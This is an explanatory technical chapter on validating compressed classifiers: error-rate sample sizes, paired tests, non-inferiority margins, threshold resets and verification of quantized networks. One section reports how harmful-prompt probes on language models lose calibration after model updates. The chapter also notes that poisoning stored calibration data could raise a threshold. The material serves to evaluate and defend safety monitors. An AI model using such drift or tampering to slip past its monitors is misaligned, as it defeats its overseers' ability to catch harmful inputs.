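Small tests reveal little about rare errors. Kaur compares error rates of 0.1% and 0.05% in a test with 520 inputs. A result with no errors is 77% as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one, so that result barely helps distinguish the two rates.

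A good network can also fail a test that allows no errors. If the camera network's true false-positive rate were 0.05%, half the limit of 0.1%, it would have only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 images without a false alarm. The engineers can allow one false alarm if they use about 4,740 images, or two if they use about 6,300. They have to choose the number of images and allowed false alarms before the test starts, because the 95% confidence level no longer holds if they keep adding images until the network passes.

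*KinyaMed* (2026) plans a test of how often a classifier labels critical cases as routine. The limit is 1%, and the assumed true rate is 0.2%. The test uses 720 cases and allows up to two errors, which gives the classifier at least an 80% chance of passing under a slightly stricter confidence rule. With 299 cases and no errors allowed, the same classifier would pass only 55% of the time.

### Estimating the false-positive rate

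If the test does produce false alarms, the engineers can estimate the rate. The number of false alarms varies by chance, with a standard deviation of roughly its square root. About 95% of results fall within two standard deviations, so a rate p measured on n images has a relative error of about

r = 2 / √(np)

Solving for n gives n = 4 / (r²p). Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, uses this rule to plan tests of security detectors:

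| False-positive rate | Within 50% | Within 25% | Within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,600 | 6,400 | 40,000 |
| 0.1% | 16,000 | 64,000 | 400,000 |
| 0.01% | 160,000 | 640,000 | 4,000,000 |

Each column corresponds to a fixed number of false alarms. Estimating the false-alarm rate to within 25% requires about 64 false alarms, whatever the rate, and estimating it to within 10% requires about 400.

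The square-root rule works poorly when there are few false alarms, and with none it would give an error of zero. The exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval avoids this. Its upper end is the false-alarm rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing the observed number of false alarms or fewer, and its lower end is the rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing that number or more.

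In Berlin's test, a fraud detector flagged 13 of 139,315 legitimate credit-card transactions, or 0.0093%. The exact 95% interval for this false-alarm rate is 0.0050% to 0.0160%. The square-root rule gives 0.0042% to 0.0145%, so it understates the upper end, the one that matters for a safety limit.

Suppose the compressed camera network flags 130 of 100,000 clear images. The measured rate is 0.130%, with an exact interval of 0.109% to 0.154%. If the risk assessment allows at most 0.15%, the test has not shown that the network meets the limit, because the interval extends above it.

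The engineers also have to decide in advance whether to use a one-sided or two-sided confidence limit. The figure of 2,995 is based on a one-sided 95% limit. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is stricter because it leaves 2.5% above it rather than 5%.

### Why both models should see the same images

Suppose that, of the same 100,000 clear images, the reference model flags 100, the compressed model flags 130, and both flag 90.

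| | Compressed: alarm | Compressed: no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Reference: alarm | 90 | 10 |
| Reference: no alarm | 40 | 99,860 |

Compression added 40 false alarms and removed 10, so the false-positive rate rose by 0.030 percentage points. Only these 50 images affect the difference. The approximate 95% interval for the net number of extra false alarms is

(40 − 10) ± 1.96 × √(40 + 10) = 16 to 44

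That is a rise of 0.016 to 0.044 percentage points. If each model had seen a different set of 100,000 images, the square root would contain 100 + 130 instead of 40 + 10. The interval would then be 0.000 to 0.060 points, more than twice as wide, because one set might have contained more confusing shadows than the other. Testing both models on the same images removes that source of chance.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends an exact, one-sided version of McNemar's 1947 test for such comparisons. If compression had no effect on the false-positive rate, each of the 50 disagreements would be equally likely to be a new false alarm or one that compression removed. The chance of 40 or more new false alarms would be about 1 in 84,000.

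They applied the test to an 8-billion-weight language model on 25,282 questions. Using 8-bit floating point in the attention layers and their stored data lowered accuracy by 0.79 percentage points, which the test detected as a real loss. This version flipped 9.0% of the answers, while another 8-bit version flipped 8.7% without a detectable loss of accuracy. Rerunning the uncompressed model or changing its software or hardware also flipped 1.3 to 2.8% of the answers.

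The paired comparison can also reduce labelling. The engineers can run both models on a long recording of mostly clear track and inspect only the images on which the models disagree. This is enough to measure the change in false alarms and to find new misses, but it cannot give the total miss rate because it does not find obstacles that both models miss.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

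A small test can easily fail to detect a large change. Suppose the engineers use only 5,000 clear images. The reference model flags 5 and the compressed model flags 8, with 4 in common, so compression adds four false alarms and removes one. If each of these five disagreements were equally likely to go either way, four or more would be new false alarms 19% of the time, so the difference is not statistically significant.

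But the approximate 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 0.03 percentage points to a rise of 0.15. The reference model's false-positive rate is about 0.1%, so the compressed model's rate could be more than double that.

In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) examined 16 published claims that a compressed language model was as good as the original. None was based on a limit, set in advance, for how large a difference would still count as equal. Singh also analyzed 1,707 comparisons from an older and a newer collection of public test results. In 69% of the older comparisons and 78% of the newer ones, the data could neither confirm that the two models' accuracies were within 2 percentage points of each other nor detect a difference.

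A non-inferiority test presumes that the compressed model is unacceptably worse than the original until the data show otherwise. The engineers first declare a margin, the largest worsening they will accept. The compressed model passes only if the whole confidence interval for the worsening stays below that margin, as *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) explains. An equivalence test also limits improvement.

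Although the rise is statistically significant, the compressed camera network passes with a margin of 0.05 percentage points because the upper end of the paired interval is 0.044. It would fail with a margin of 0.04, and it would fail even at 0.05 if the original and compressed networks were tested on separate sets of images. The miss rate needs a separate test.

If the risk assessment sets an absolute limit on the rate, the engineers should test the compressed model directly against that limit, because a model can pass a non-inferiority test and still exceed it. The reference model's rate of 0.1% is an estimate, with an exact interval of 0.081% to 0.122%. Adding the margin of 0.05 percentage points gives 0.15%, but the compressed model's own interval reaches 0.154%.

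The number of images needed for a non-inferiority test depends on how often the two models disagree. Adapting Singh's formula, an 80% chance of passing at one-sided 95% confidence requires about

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × d / (margin − true rise)²

Here d is the share of images on which the models disagree, 0.05% in the example. With a margin of 0.05 percentage points, the engineers need about 12,400 images if the false-positive rate has not changed, and about 77,000 if it has risen by 0.03 points. The first figure is rough because the models would be expected to disagree on only about six of those images.

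Singh uses the same formula for two-sided equivalence, where it underestimates the number of inputs needed. If there is no true difference, the model would have only a 60% chance of passing with the number the formula gives. Raising that chance to 80% requires about 38% more inputs.

### Neighboring images count for less

All the sample sizes above assume independent images, but consecutive video images show almost the same scene. If the data come in groups of m images, the standard correction divides the number of images by

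1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where ρ is the correlation between errors on images in the same group. Suppose the 100,000 clear images come from 5,000 scenes of 20 images each, and ρ is 0.5. The divisor is 10.5, so the images provide only as much information as about 9,500 independent ones.

If the disagreements between the two models are correlated to the same degree, the paired interval in the earlier result becomes 3.2 times as wide. It would run from a fall of 0.015 percentage points to a rise of 0.075, so the compressed network would no longer pass with a margin of 0.05.

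Testers have to calculate the correlation between images in the same group from the classifier's decisions at the threshold in use. Noonan (2026), in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, shows that the correlation of the scores can give a wrong answer, because images in the same group can tend to fall on the same side of a threshold even when their scores are uncorrelated. In one set of documents, 1,000 entries gave as much information as about 217 independent ones for a threshold at the median and 621 for a threshold at the 95th percentile.

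Continuous video has no obvious groups, but *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) gives a rule for correlations that fade exponentially over time. If they fade over about τ images, k images are worth about k/(2τ) independent ones. With τ = 10, the 100,000 images would be worth about 5,000.

Test cases can also be related outside video. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that allowing for related questions could triple the standard error in tests of language models, which is equivalent to losing eight-ninths of the data. The 720 test cases in *KinyaMed* come from a small set of seed phrases, so they may provide much less evidence than the calculation assumes.

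One practical solution is to treat each journey as a single unit. The engineers draw whole journeys at random from the test data, with repeats, and recalculate the error rate. They do this thousands of times to see how much the rate varies. This method is called bootstrapping, and Valot and colleagues use a form of it to check the performance of their helicopter weight estimator. Bootstrapping needs many journeys, because the engineers would learn little about other routes or seasons by drawing repeatedly from three or four.

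### When hazardous examples are scarce

Clear track is easy to record, but obstacles are rare. Confirming a miss rate below 1% takes 299 independent obstacles with no misses, and thirty images of the same pallet count as one obstacle. If an obstacle appears once per 1,000 hours, as in the earlier hazard calculation, collecting 299 would take 299,000 hours, or about 82 years for a train running ten hours a day.

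Engineers therefore have to stage obstacles on a test track or reuse recordings from many trains. The miss rate they measure applies to the mix of obstacles in the test. If half the staged obstacles are brightly colored boxes in sunshine, the rate may be much lower than in service. They can correct for this by weighting each kind of obstacle by how often it occurs in service, if they know that.

Even ordinary test sets can be unrepresentative. Shin found that a 1,000-image subset of ImageNet overstated accuracy by an average of 9.8 percentage points compared with the full 50,000 images. That gap is far too large to be chance in a random sample, so the subset was probably easier. The subset also reversed the apparent direction of three quantization effects.

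Testing each hazard group separately makes the shortage worse. If the test includes 20 obstacles in fog and the compressed network detects them all, the miss rate in fog could still be as high as 13.9% at 95% confidence. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) quotes EASA's objective IMP-09, under which stability tests should cover normal, edge and corner cases throughout the operating conditions. For some groups, engineers may only be able to report a high upper limit on the miss rate. The risk assessment should then use that limit instead of the average miss rate for all obstacles.

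Individual flips are useful even when there are too few to estimate a rate. If the reference model detected a person lying between the rails and the compressed model did not, the engineers should look at the image and both scores. They can then stage similar scenes to check whether the miss is part of a pattern.

If each group has a limit, the engineers can require the network to pass a separate 95% test for every group. The chance of wrongly accepting a network that exceeds any of the limits is then at most 5%. However, a network that meets every limit has more chances to fail through bad luck, so each group needs enough examples to make passing likely.

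### Reusing the test images

Engineers rarely test only one compressed version. If a version fails, they may change the bit-width or the activation ranges and test again on the same images. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains that such repeated adjustments can fit a model to the test data.

Suppose 20 versions all have a false-positive rate exactly at the limit, and each has a 5% chance of passing. If their results were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be 64%. Versions of the same network make many of the same errors, so the real chance is probably lower. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) presents similarity between models as one reason why reusing test sets has done less harm than theory suggests.

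The simplest protection is to choose the compressed version using one set of images and keep another set for a single final test. If the engineers cannot set aside a second set, they can make each test stricter. For 20 planned versions, they could allow each one a 0.25% chance of passing wrongly, which keeps the chance of any wrong pass at 5% or less. Showing that a version meets a 0.1% limit would then take 5,989 images without an error, instead of 2,995. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) develops more efficient procedures that use the similarity between successive versions.

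Repeated non-inferiority tests can also let small losses add up, a problem known as bio-creep. Suppose engineers update the camera network five times, and each update raises the false-positive rate by 0.04 percentage points. Each update could pass with a margin of 0.05 points if the test were large enough, but together they would triple the rate from 0.1% to 0.3%. In simulations of updates to medical software, *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) found that simple approval rules often allowed this kind of decline. Comparing every new version with the original reference model, and with the fixed limits in the risk assessment, prevents the margins from adding up.

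## When is it enough to reset the threshold?

Resetting the threshold is the easiest remedy for shifted scores. The engineers run the compressed network, without retraining it, on stored benign images and choose a new threshold from the results. For a target false-positive rate of 0.1%, they could sort the scores of 100,000 images of clear track and set the threshold at the 100th highest. They need no new labels because they already know that the images are benign.

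Resetting the threshold brings the compressed network's false-positive rate to the target by moving the operating point along the network's ROC curve. It doesn't change the curve itself, so a reset is enough only if the network still detects enough hazards at that false-positive rate.

### What a new threshold can restore

Suppose the engineers have ten clear images and five images of obstacles, and they accept one false alarm in ten clear images. The tables below list only the three highest clear scores, since the other seven are too low to matter. In the first table, compression has lowered every score by 0.10.

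| Network and threshold | Highest clear scores | Obstacle scores | False alarms | Detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, 0.80 | 0.82, 0.65, 0.55 | 0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.84, 0.78 | 1 of 10 | 4 of 5 |
| Compressed, 0.80 | 0.72, 0.55, 0.45 | 0.85, 0.81, 0.78, 0.74, 0.68 | 0 of 10 | 2 of 5 |
| Compressed, 0.72 | the same | the same | 1 of 10 | 4 of 5 |

A threshold of 0.72 restores both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate because compression did not change the ranking of the images by score. Resetting the threshold would work equally well if compression had multiplied all the scores by the same positive factor.

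In the next table, compression has mixed the two classes.

| Network and threshold | Highest clear scores | Obstacle scores | False alarms | Detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, 0.80 | 0.82, 0.65, 0.55 | 0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.84, 0.78 | 1 of 10 | 4 of 5 |
| Compressed, 0.80 | 0.86, 0.83, 0.62 | 0.93, 0.88, 0.81, 0.76, 0.60 | 2 of 10 | 3 of 5 |
| Compressed, 0.86 | the same | the same | 1 of 10 | 2 of 5 |
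| Compressed, 0.76 | the same | the same | 2 of 10 | 4 of 5 |

Resetting the threshold to 0.86 brings false alarms back to one in ten, but the classifier misses one more obstacle. Detecting four obstacles again requires a threshold of 0.76, which produces two false alarms.

Engineers can check whether resetting the threshold is enough by finding the lowest threshold that meets the limit on false positives and the highest that meets the limit on misses. After the common shift, any threshold above 0.55 and up to 0.74 meets both limits. After the mixing, no threshold does, because it would have to be above 0.83 and no higher than 0.76.

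Benign scores alone cannot show whether resetting the threshold is enough. In the earlier bell-curve example, a 10% stretch and random noise widened the spread of the benign logits by the same amount, so both require the same new threshold. Suppose the obstacle logits have the same spread as the benign ones, and the reference model misses 5% of obstacles at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. With the new threshold, the miss rate returns to 5% after the stretch but rises to about 11% after the noise.

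Strict limits on misses can also raise false alarms to the maximum allowed. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) sets thresholds from labelled images of fires instead of benign images. When an image's score was that of its highest-scoring region, the two small detectors needed thresholds of 0.277 and 0.420 to keep misses at 5%. Tightening the limit on misses from 5% to 1% raised false-positive rates from 1.2–3.0% to 6.7–21.9% across the detectors and scoring rules.

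### Resets on compressed systems

Zhou (2026), in *Investigating Spatiotemporal Redundancy in Video Transformer for Collision Anticipation*, measured how much a new threshold helps a pruned network that predicts collisions from dashcam video. Zhou switched off a growing share of the inner units in each layer, starting with those that least influenced the collision score, and did not retrain the network. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of the detection rate and one minus the false-positive rate, so guessing gives 50%.

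| Units kept | AUROC | Balanced accuracy at 0.5 | Balanced accuracy at new threshold | Standard deviation of logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.793 | 71.2% | 71.6% | 2.51 |
| 80% | 0.785 | 69.5% | 70.9% | 1.85 |
| 50% | 0.753 | 57.5% | 67.7% | 0.84 |
| 30% | 0.641 | 55.1% | 59.3% | 0.52 |
| 20% | 0.416 | 48.9% | 49.9% | 0.12 |

Zhou found that resetting the threshold of a real pruned network recovered about three quarters of the lost balanced accuracy with half the units left, but only about a quarter with 30% left. Moderate pruning had mostly moved the logits closer together, while heavier pruning also made the network rank clips in the wrong order. Varshney found the same contrast in constructed data.

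Quantization can also cause losses that resetting the threshold can't repair. *Detecting Unreliable Classifications from Quantized Models* suggests recalibrating ViT-B/16 and Wide ResNet-50 after 8-bit conversion. But their AUROC had fallen by about 5% and 8%, so recalibration could recover only part of the loss.

Checking only benign inputs can also miss lost detections when every version has its own threshold. Chen and Yu (2026), in *A Calibration-Referenced Protocol for Measuring Decision Stability under Reference Bank Compression*, studied a system that finds defective products by comparing photographs with stored features of reference examples. They compressed the stored features, not the network, and reset the threshold each time for a nominal false-positive rate of 1%.

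In one collection, compression to about 1% of the original size changed 15 of 1,152 decisions on normal images (1.3%) and 81 of 288 decisions (28%) on defects whose scores before compression were among the 20% closest to the threshold. This overstates the difference between the classes because it compares only the defects closest to the threshold with all the normal images. Each threshold was also set using only 32 images, so a 1% threshold was just the highest of 32 scores. But in a test on metal nuts, no decisions changed on the normal images set aside for checking, while 71 of 109 changed in the test set that included defects.

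### Keeping the true rate below its target

A threshold set at the 100th-highest score in a sample of 100,000 benign inputs gives a false-positive rate of 0.1% in that sample, but the rate in service may be higher. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) set a threshold for each of 1,000 simulated data sets so that at most 5% of the benign inputs scored above it. The true false-positive rate exceeded 5% about half the time.

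They propose a stricter rule for the Neyman–Pearson approach. The engineers score n benign inputs that had no part in building the model, sort the scores from lowest to highest and use the kth score as the threshold. The alarm sounds only for scores above it. The chance that the true false-positive rate exceeds a limit α is then at most

v(k) = the sum, for j from k to n, of C(n, j) × (1 − α)^j × α^(n − j)

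Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j inputs out of n. The engineers pick the smallest k for which v(k) is no larger than δ, the risk they are willing to take.

Exactly a share α of all benign inputs would exceed the ideal threshold. The kth score can be below that threshold only if at least k of the n inputs score below it. The formula works because it adds up the chances of that happening.

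Suppose the engineers have 10,000 independent images of clear track, want a false-alarm rate of at most 0.1%, and accept a 5% risk of exceeding it. On average, ten images score above the ideal threshold. The chance that no more than four do is 2.9%, and the chance that no more than five do is 6.7%. The rule therefore gives k = 9,996, so the threshold is the fifth-highest score and four stored images lie above it. If the engineers had instead flagged the ten highest scores, the true rate would have had about a 46% chance of exceeding the limit.

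This caution makes the network miss more obstacles than it would at the limit. With the fifth-highest score as the threshold, the true false-positive rate averages about 0.05%, half the limit. Using more images reduces the number of extra misses. With 100,000 images, the rule allows 83 to score above the threshold, compared with 100 for the plain quantile.

The rule also needs a minimum number of benign inputs, because with too few, even the highest score among them may be too low a threshold. When α and δ are both 5%, the minimum is 59. For the camera network's limit of 0.1%, it is 2,995, the same number an error-free test needs at that limit. *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) restates the rule with both limits at 10% by default, which lowers the minimum to 22.

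Tong and colleagues assume that the benign inputs are independent and come from the same source as those in service. Neighboring video images are not independent, as the previous section explained. Images used to set activation ranges or retrain a pruned network are also unsuitable for setting the threshold, because they influenced the scores. Coarse scores can also rule out a usable threshold. If more than 0.1% of clear images share the highest 8-bit score, only a threshold above every possible score meets the false-alarm limit, so the alarm never sounds.

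### Converting every score to a false-positive rate

One classifier may trigger several actions, each with its own threshold. A train could sound its horn at a threshold with a 1% false-positive rate and brake at one with a much lower rate, and both thresholds would need to be reset after compression. Berlin avoids separate resets by converting the whole range of raw scores to a scale on which each value has a fixed meaning.

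The method starts by sorting the scores of n benign inputs. The kth-highest score gets a false-positive rate of

(k − 0.3175) / (n + 0.365)

Because the threshold is set from the sample's own scores, a new benign input typically exceeds it at a rate slightly below k/n. Linear interpolation fills the gaps between the sorted scores. A fixed logarithmic scale then assigns 0.30 to a false-positive rate of 1%, 0.50 to 0.1%, 0.70 to 0.01% and 0.85 to 0.001%.

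The engineers refit this conversion for each new version of the model. An alarm set at 0.50 then keeps a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, even if the raw score behind it has changed. The conversion takes up less than 200 kilobytes.

Berlin fitted the conversion for a fraud detector on 59,706 legitimate credit-card transactions and checked it on 139,315 others.

| New score | Raw score | Target false-positive rate | Measured rate | Relative error |
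|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0008 | 10% | 10.053% | 0.5% |
| 0.30 | 0.0036 | 1% | 1.023% | 2.2% |
| 0.50 | 0.0207 | 0.1% | 0.1005% | 0.5% |
| 0.70 | 0.9993 | 0.01% | 0.0093% | 7.2% |

The error in the last row is uncertain because it is based on the 13 false alarms mentioned earlier. The fitting sample had only about six scores above that threshold, and the method extrapolates for much rarer events. Berlin estimates that getting within 50% of the true rate at a target of 0.001% would take about 1.5 million benign inputs.

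The experiment covers one version of one detector. It shows that the conversion fits new data from the same source, but it does not test whether the conversion still fits after the model is updated or compressed.

Berlin also treats detection quality separately. The fraud detector caught 83% of fraud at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A detector that caught almost no fraud could have the same scale, so engineers still need to compare detection rates at a fixed false-positive rate before releasing a new version.

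### A frozen threshold through 16 model updates

Shire and Kim provide the most detailed measurements of how a fixed threshold performs when the underlying model changes. They studied updates to language models, not compression, and kept each probe for harmful prompts and its threshold unchanged through the update.

The researchers set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts on the old model, then ran the same prompts through the new model. The study covers 16 public updates in 18 tests, with models of up to 9 billion weights. To reduce the influence of chance, the researchers split the benign prompts 1,000 times into one part for setting the threshold and another for testing it.

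The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of the nine tests that started from base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. In nine later tests, mostly on models that already followed instructions, the rate at least doubled in two and fell by more than half in one. The two groups also differed in how the models received the prompts, so the kind of update may not explain the difference.

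| Update | Change in false-positive rate | Detection before | Detection after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base to instruct | × 17.4 | 39.6% | 79.1% | 0.917 | 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to instruct | × 6.8 | 41.3% | 68.1% | 0.920 | 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B | × 3.2 | 42.0% | 57.0% | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| OLMo 2 7B, one later training step | × 1.05 | 82.9% | 83.7% | 0.986 | 0.986 |
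| Mistral 7B Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | × 0.055 | 73.8% | 36.5% | 0.978 | 0.973 |

The first row is the worst case mentioned earlier, in which the average false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The factor of 17.4 is larger than the ratio of these averages because it is an average of ratios. The probe's AUROC fell by 0.0058, the largest change in any of the 18 tests. A rule based on Duan's AUROC criteria would not have flagged any of the probes as out of date.

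The Mistral Instruct update had the opposite effect. False positives almost disappeared, but the probe missed nearly two thirds of the harmful prompts, up from about a quarter.

The results depended partly on the target false-positive rate. When the threshold was set for 5% false positives, the actual rate at least doubled in five of the 18 tests and fell by more than half in one. In five other tests, the rate had at least doubled at the 1% target but did not at 5%. The increases in those tests at the 1% target were only 2.1 to 3.2 times.

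Shire and Kim also fine-tuned one model themselves. Training on safety examples moved the false-positive rate five to seven times as far from its target, on a logarithmic scale, as training on general instructions did. Moving unchanged weights to a different graphics card altered the rate by less than 0.3%, so the type of processor does not explain the shifts. When a small neural network replaced the linear probe, the false-positive rate still at least doubled in seven of the nine tests on base models.

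### Two numbers that explain most of the change

Shire and Kim's two-moment model describes the benign scores by their mean and standard deviation. If these were μ₀ and σ₀ before the update and μ₁ and σ₁ afterwards, it moves each old score x to

new score = μ₁ + (x − μ₀) × σ₁ / σ₀

The model's estimate of the false-positive rate is the share of these new scores at or above the old threshold. The scores are shifted and stretched as in the straight-line equation for compressed logits, but without the noise.

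Predictions for the later updates were written down before any results were seen. Across 63 combinations of update and layer, the two-moment model's estimate of the change was within a factor of 1.5 of the measured change 90.5% of the time, compared with 73.0% for a model that used only the shift. In the 22 harder cases, where the rate had changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the two-moment model succeeded in 17 and the shift-only model in nine. Because the two-moment model uses scores from after the update, it can explain the change but can't forecast it.

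The same two numbers also give a quick check that needs no new labels. It assumes bell-shaped scores and estimates the change in the false-positive rate from stored benign prompts:

estimated ratio = Q((T − μ₁) / σ₁) / Q((T − μ₀) / σ₀)

T is the old threshold and Q is the tail share used earlier. The check raises a warning if the ratio is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the earlier bell-curve example with a 0.1% target, a shift of 0.2 gives a ratio of 1.9, which doesn't trigger a warning. The same shift with a 10% wider spread gives 4.3, which does.

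Across 156 combinations of update and layer, the check flagged 91.8% of the cases in which the rate had doubled or halved, and passed 89.8% of the others. The rule based on AUROC flagged only 1.9% of the cases in which the rate had doubled or halved. A standard test for any change in the score distribution flagged 96.6% of them but passed only 54.3% of the others.

Counting the stored prompts that reached the old threshold did about as well as the check, with 93.6% caught and 88.6% passed. Engineers with a large store of clear images therefore have little reason to rely on the bell curve, which may fit the far tail badly.

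### The reset restored one rate

When Shire and Kim reset the threshold using 1,000 stored benign prompts, the false-positive rate, averaged over many resets, returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine tests on base models. A single reset can miss the target by much more because it depends on the ten highest scores. Shire and Kim acknowledge that their reset lacks the guarantee that Tong and colleagues provide. With 1,000 prompts and a 5% risk of exceeding the target, Tong and colleagues' rule would leave four prompts above the threshold instead of ten.

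Resetting the threshold did not always restore the detection rate. After the Mistral 7B update in the table's first row, the detection rate with the reset threshold was 35.1%, down from 39.6% before the update. On a second set of prompts, it was 62.6%, down from 71.3%. In the other seven tests, it was close to the old rate or higher. AUROC had changed by less than 0.006 in all nine tests, so a stable AUROC does not show that a reset will restore detection at a strict threshold.

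A repair meant to improve AUROC may not restore the false-positive rate. Shire and Kim tried mapping the new model's activations back to the old ones, as Duan had done. With an ordinary linear map, the false-positive rate was off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases. With a map limited to rotations and reflections, it was off by that much in 13.

According to an anonymous study cited by Shire and Kim, a reset works only if the stored benign inputs come from the population for which the operators validated the threshold. For the camera network, a threshold set on summer footage could be wrong in winter. The stored images also need protection from tampering, because a few high-scoring obstacles hidden among them could raise the threshold enough to cause many misses.

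Resetting the threshold on unlabelled recordings from service is risky, because any hazards in them are counted as false alarms and push the threshold too high. Shire and Kim kept the same share of incoming prompts above the threshold while the proportion of harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5%. The false-positive rate dropped to less than a third of its target, and the probe detected only 21 to 32% of harmful prompts. The risk is greatest when hazards are about as common as the false alarms that the target allows. If one image in 100,000 shows an obstacle and the threshold is set to flag one image in 100,000 to meet the false-alarm target, detected obstacles will make up nearly all the flagged images.

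Compression may cause the kind of shift that a reset can correct. In the compression study that Shire and Kim summarize, subtracting the compressed model's average activations restored most of the probe's lost detections in the main layers studied. A shift shared across inputs was probably the main cause of that loss, so a lower threshold should have helped too.

### Does a new threshold need approval?

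Resetting the threshold changes both the miss rate and the false-positive rate, and the risk assessment depends on both. If the engineers compress the network before approval, they can set the threshold on the final version and submit the network and threshold together. If they compress it afterwards, the compression already requires the change analysis described earlier, which should also cover the new threshold.

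A reset that preserves the agreed false-positive rate can still change the miss rate. A regulator who approved a train alarm on the basis of its miss rate would therefore need new evidence about that rate. One argument for resetting without approval is that false alarms stay at the agreed rate. Cisco, where Berlin works, takes a similar view of updates to its security products. A customer who accepts the blocking of one harmless request in 1,000 should not find after an update that the system blocks one in 200. This is a sensible promise about false alarms.

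Cisco releases each detector together with its new conversion or new raw thresholds. For a safety alarm, the detector and its conversion or thresholds should probably be approved together. A new conversion still needs approval because the documented threshold could stay at 0.50 even though the raw score that makes the train brake had changed.

Approval could also cover a procedure for future resets. The procedure would specify the stored images, the target false-positive rate and the rule for choosing the threshold. It would also set a maximum miss rate, to be tested on fresh obstacle images, and limit how far the threshold may move before the engineers must investigate. A medical device manufacturer could propose such a procedure in a change control plan. Under the EU AI Act, a provider could describe it in the initial assessment.

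### When to retrain or compress less

If no threshold meets the limits on both false positives and misses, engineers have to change the compressed network. The simplest option is milder compression. In Zhou's experiment, keeping 80% of the units instead of 50% brought balanced accuracy at the new threshold to within a percentage point of the original network's. When Chen and Yu stored their reference features as 8-bit integers, at 25% of the original size instead of 10%, less than 0.05% of decisions changed, down from between 0.5% and 2.7%.

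The engineers may also be able to keep the network small by compressing it differently. Biswas (2026), in *Input-Layer Starvation*, removed 80% of the weights from every layer of a detector that sorts network traffic into 34 types. The first layer had only 192 weights and kept 38, which disconnected almost half its filters from the input. The share of harmless traffic that set off an alert roughly doubled from 29%, and the detector mislabeled many attacks, which changing the alarm threshold cannot correct.

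Leaving those 192 weights in place prevented nearly all the damage, as did removing the smallest weights across the whole network instead of removing the same share from each layer. After the damage had occurred, re-estimating the batch-normalization statistics on unlabelled data reduced the false-alert rate to 33% without changing any weights.

For quantized networks, engineers can give more bits to the layers most affected. In *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It*, Zhou, Zirilli and colleagues (2026) tested this on search models. They added precision where quantization had most changed the gap between the two highest scores. This gave up to three quarters of the benefit of adding a bit throughout the network, with half as many added bits.

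Retraining makes sense when the chip leaves no room for a larger network and these simpler changes are not enough. It can separate the classes again, but it also changes the scores of images the compressed network was already classifying well. Engineers should therefore set the threshold only after the last change to the network, then measure both error rates on images they have not used before.

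## What can be proved about a compressed network?

A formal proof about a network covers every input in a stated region, while a test covers only the inputs that the engineers ran. For example, if each pixel in a 28-by-28 image of a handwritten digit can become up to three gray levels lighter or darker, each pixel has seven possible values and the region contains about 10^662 images. No computer could test them all, but a verifier, a program that analyzes the network's arithmetic, can sometimes prove that the network gives every one of them the same label.

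For the camera network, the region might be all images within three gray levels of one photograph of a pallet. The property to prove might be that the logit stays at or above 1.39, which corresponds to the 0.80 threshold.

A verifier may find a proof, find a counterexample or stop without a result. A sound verifier never reports a false proof. A complete verifier always finds either a proof or a counterexample, given unlimited time. Fast verifiers are often sound but incomplete, because they overestimate the range of possible outputs and so fail to prove some true properties.

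### The ACAS Xu networks

Many verification studies use the same benchmark, a set of 45 small networks for the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu. *ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) describes how the networks work. Each receives five numbers: the distance to another aircraft, two angles and the two aircraft's speeds. Six hidden layers of 50 neurons each turn these into five scores between −0.5 and 0.5, one for each piece of advice: "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The pilot gets the advice with the lowest score.

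These networks have no fixed threshold, so compression changes the advice only if it reverses the order of the two lowest scores. If no score moves by more than 0.05, the margin condition described earlier guarantees that the advice stays the same wherever the two lowest scores differ by more than 0.10.

### Why a proof for the original may fail for the copy

Most verifiers assume that a network computes with real numbers of unlimited precision. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020) explains that a property can hold in one kind of arithmetic and fail in another, so a proof has to specify which kind the network uses.

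A property proved for the original network can fail after compression. Suppose a score is 0.30a + 0.30b, where a and b both lie between 0.98 and 1. The score is always at least 0.588, so a verifier could prove that it never falls below 0.58. Rounding to the 4-bit grid from the first section changes each weight to 0.2857. The score is then at most about 0.571, so the property fails for every input in the region.

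Much smaller rounding errors can also invalidate a proof. Henzinger and colleagues describe how Jia and Rinard exploited tiny numerical differences to find counterexamples in the ordinary 32-bit version of a network that a verifier had proved robust in real arithmetic. A verifier's own calculations can introduce rounding errors too, so Paulsen and colleagues round every lower bound down and every upper bound up.

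Adding bits to a quantized network doesn't reliably restore a property such as robustness. *QVIP* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) cites a finding by Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner that a network quantized after training can be robust at one bit-width but not at a higher one, or vice versa. A proof of robustness for the 8-bit version therefore doesn't cover the 10-bit version.

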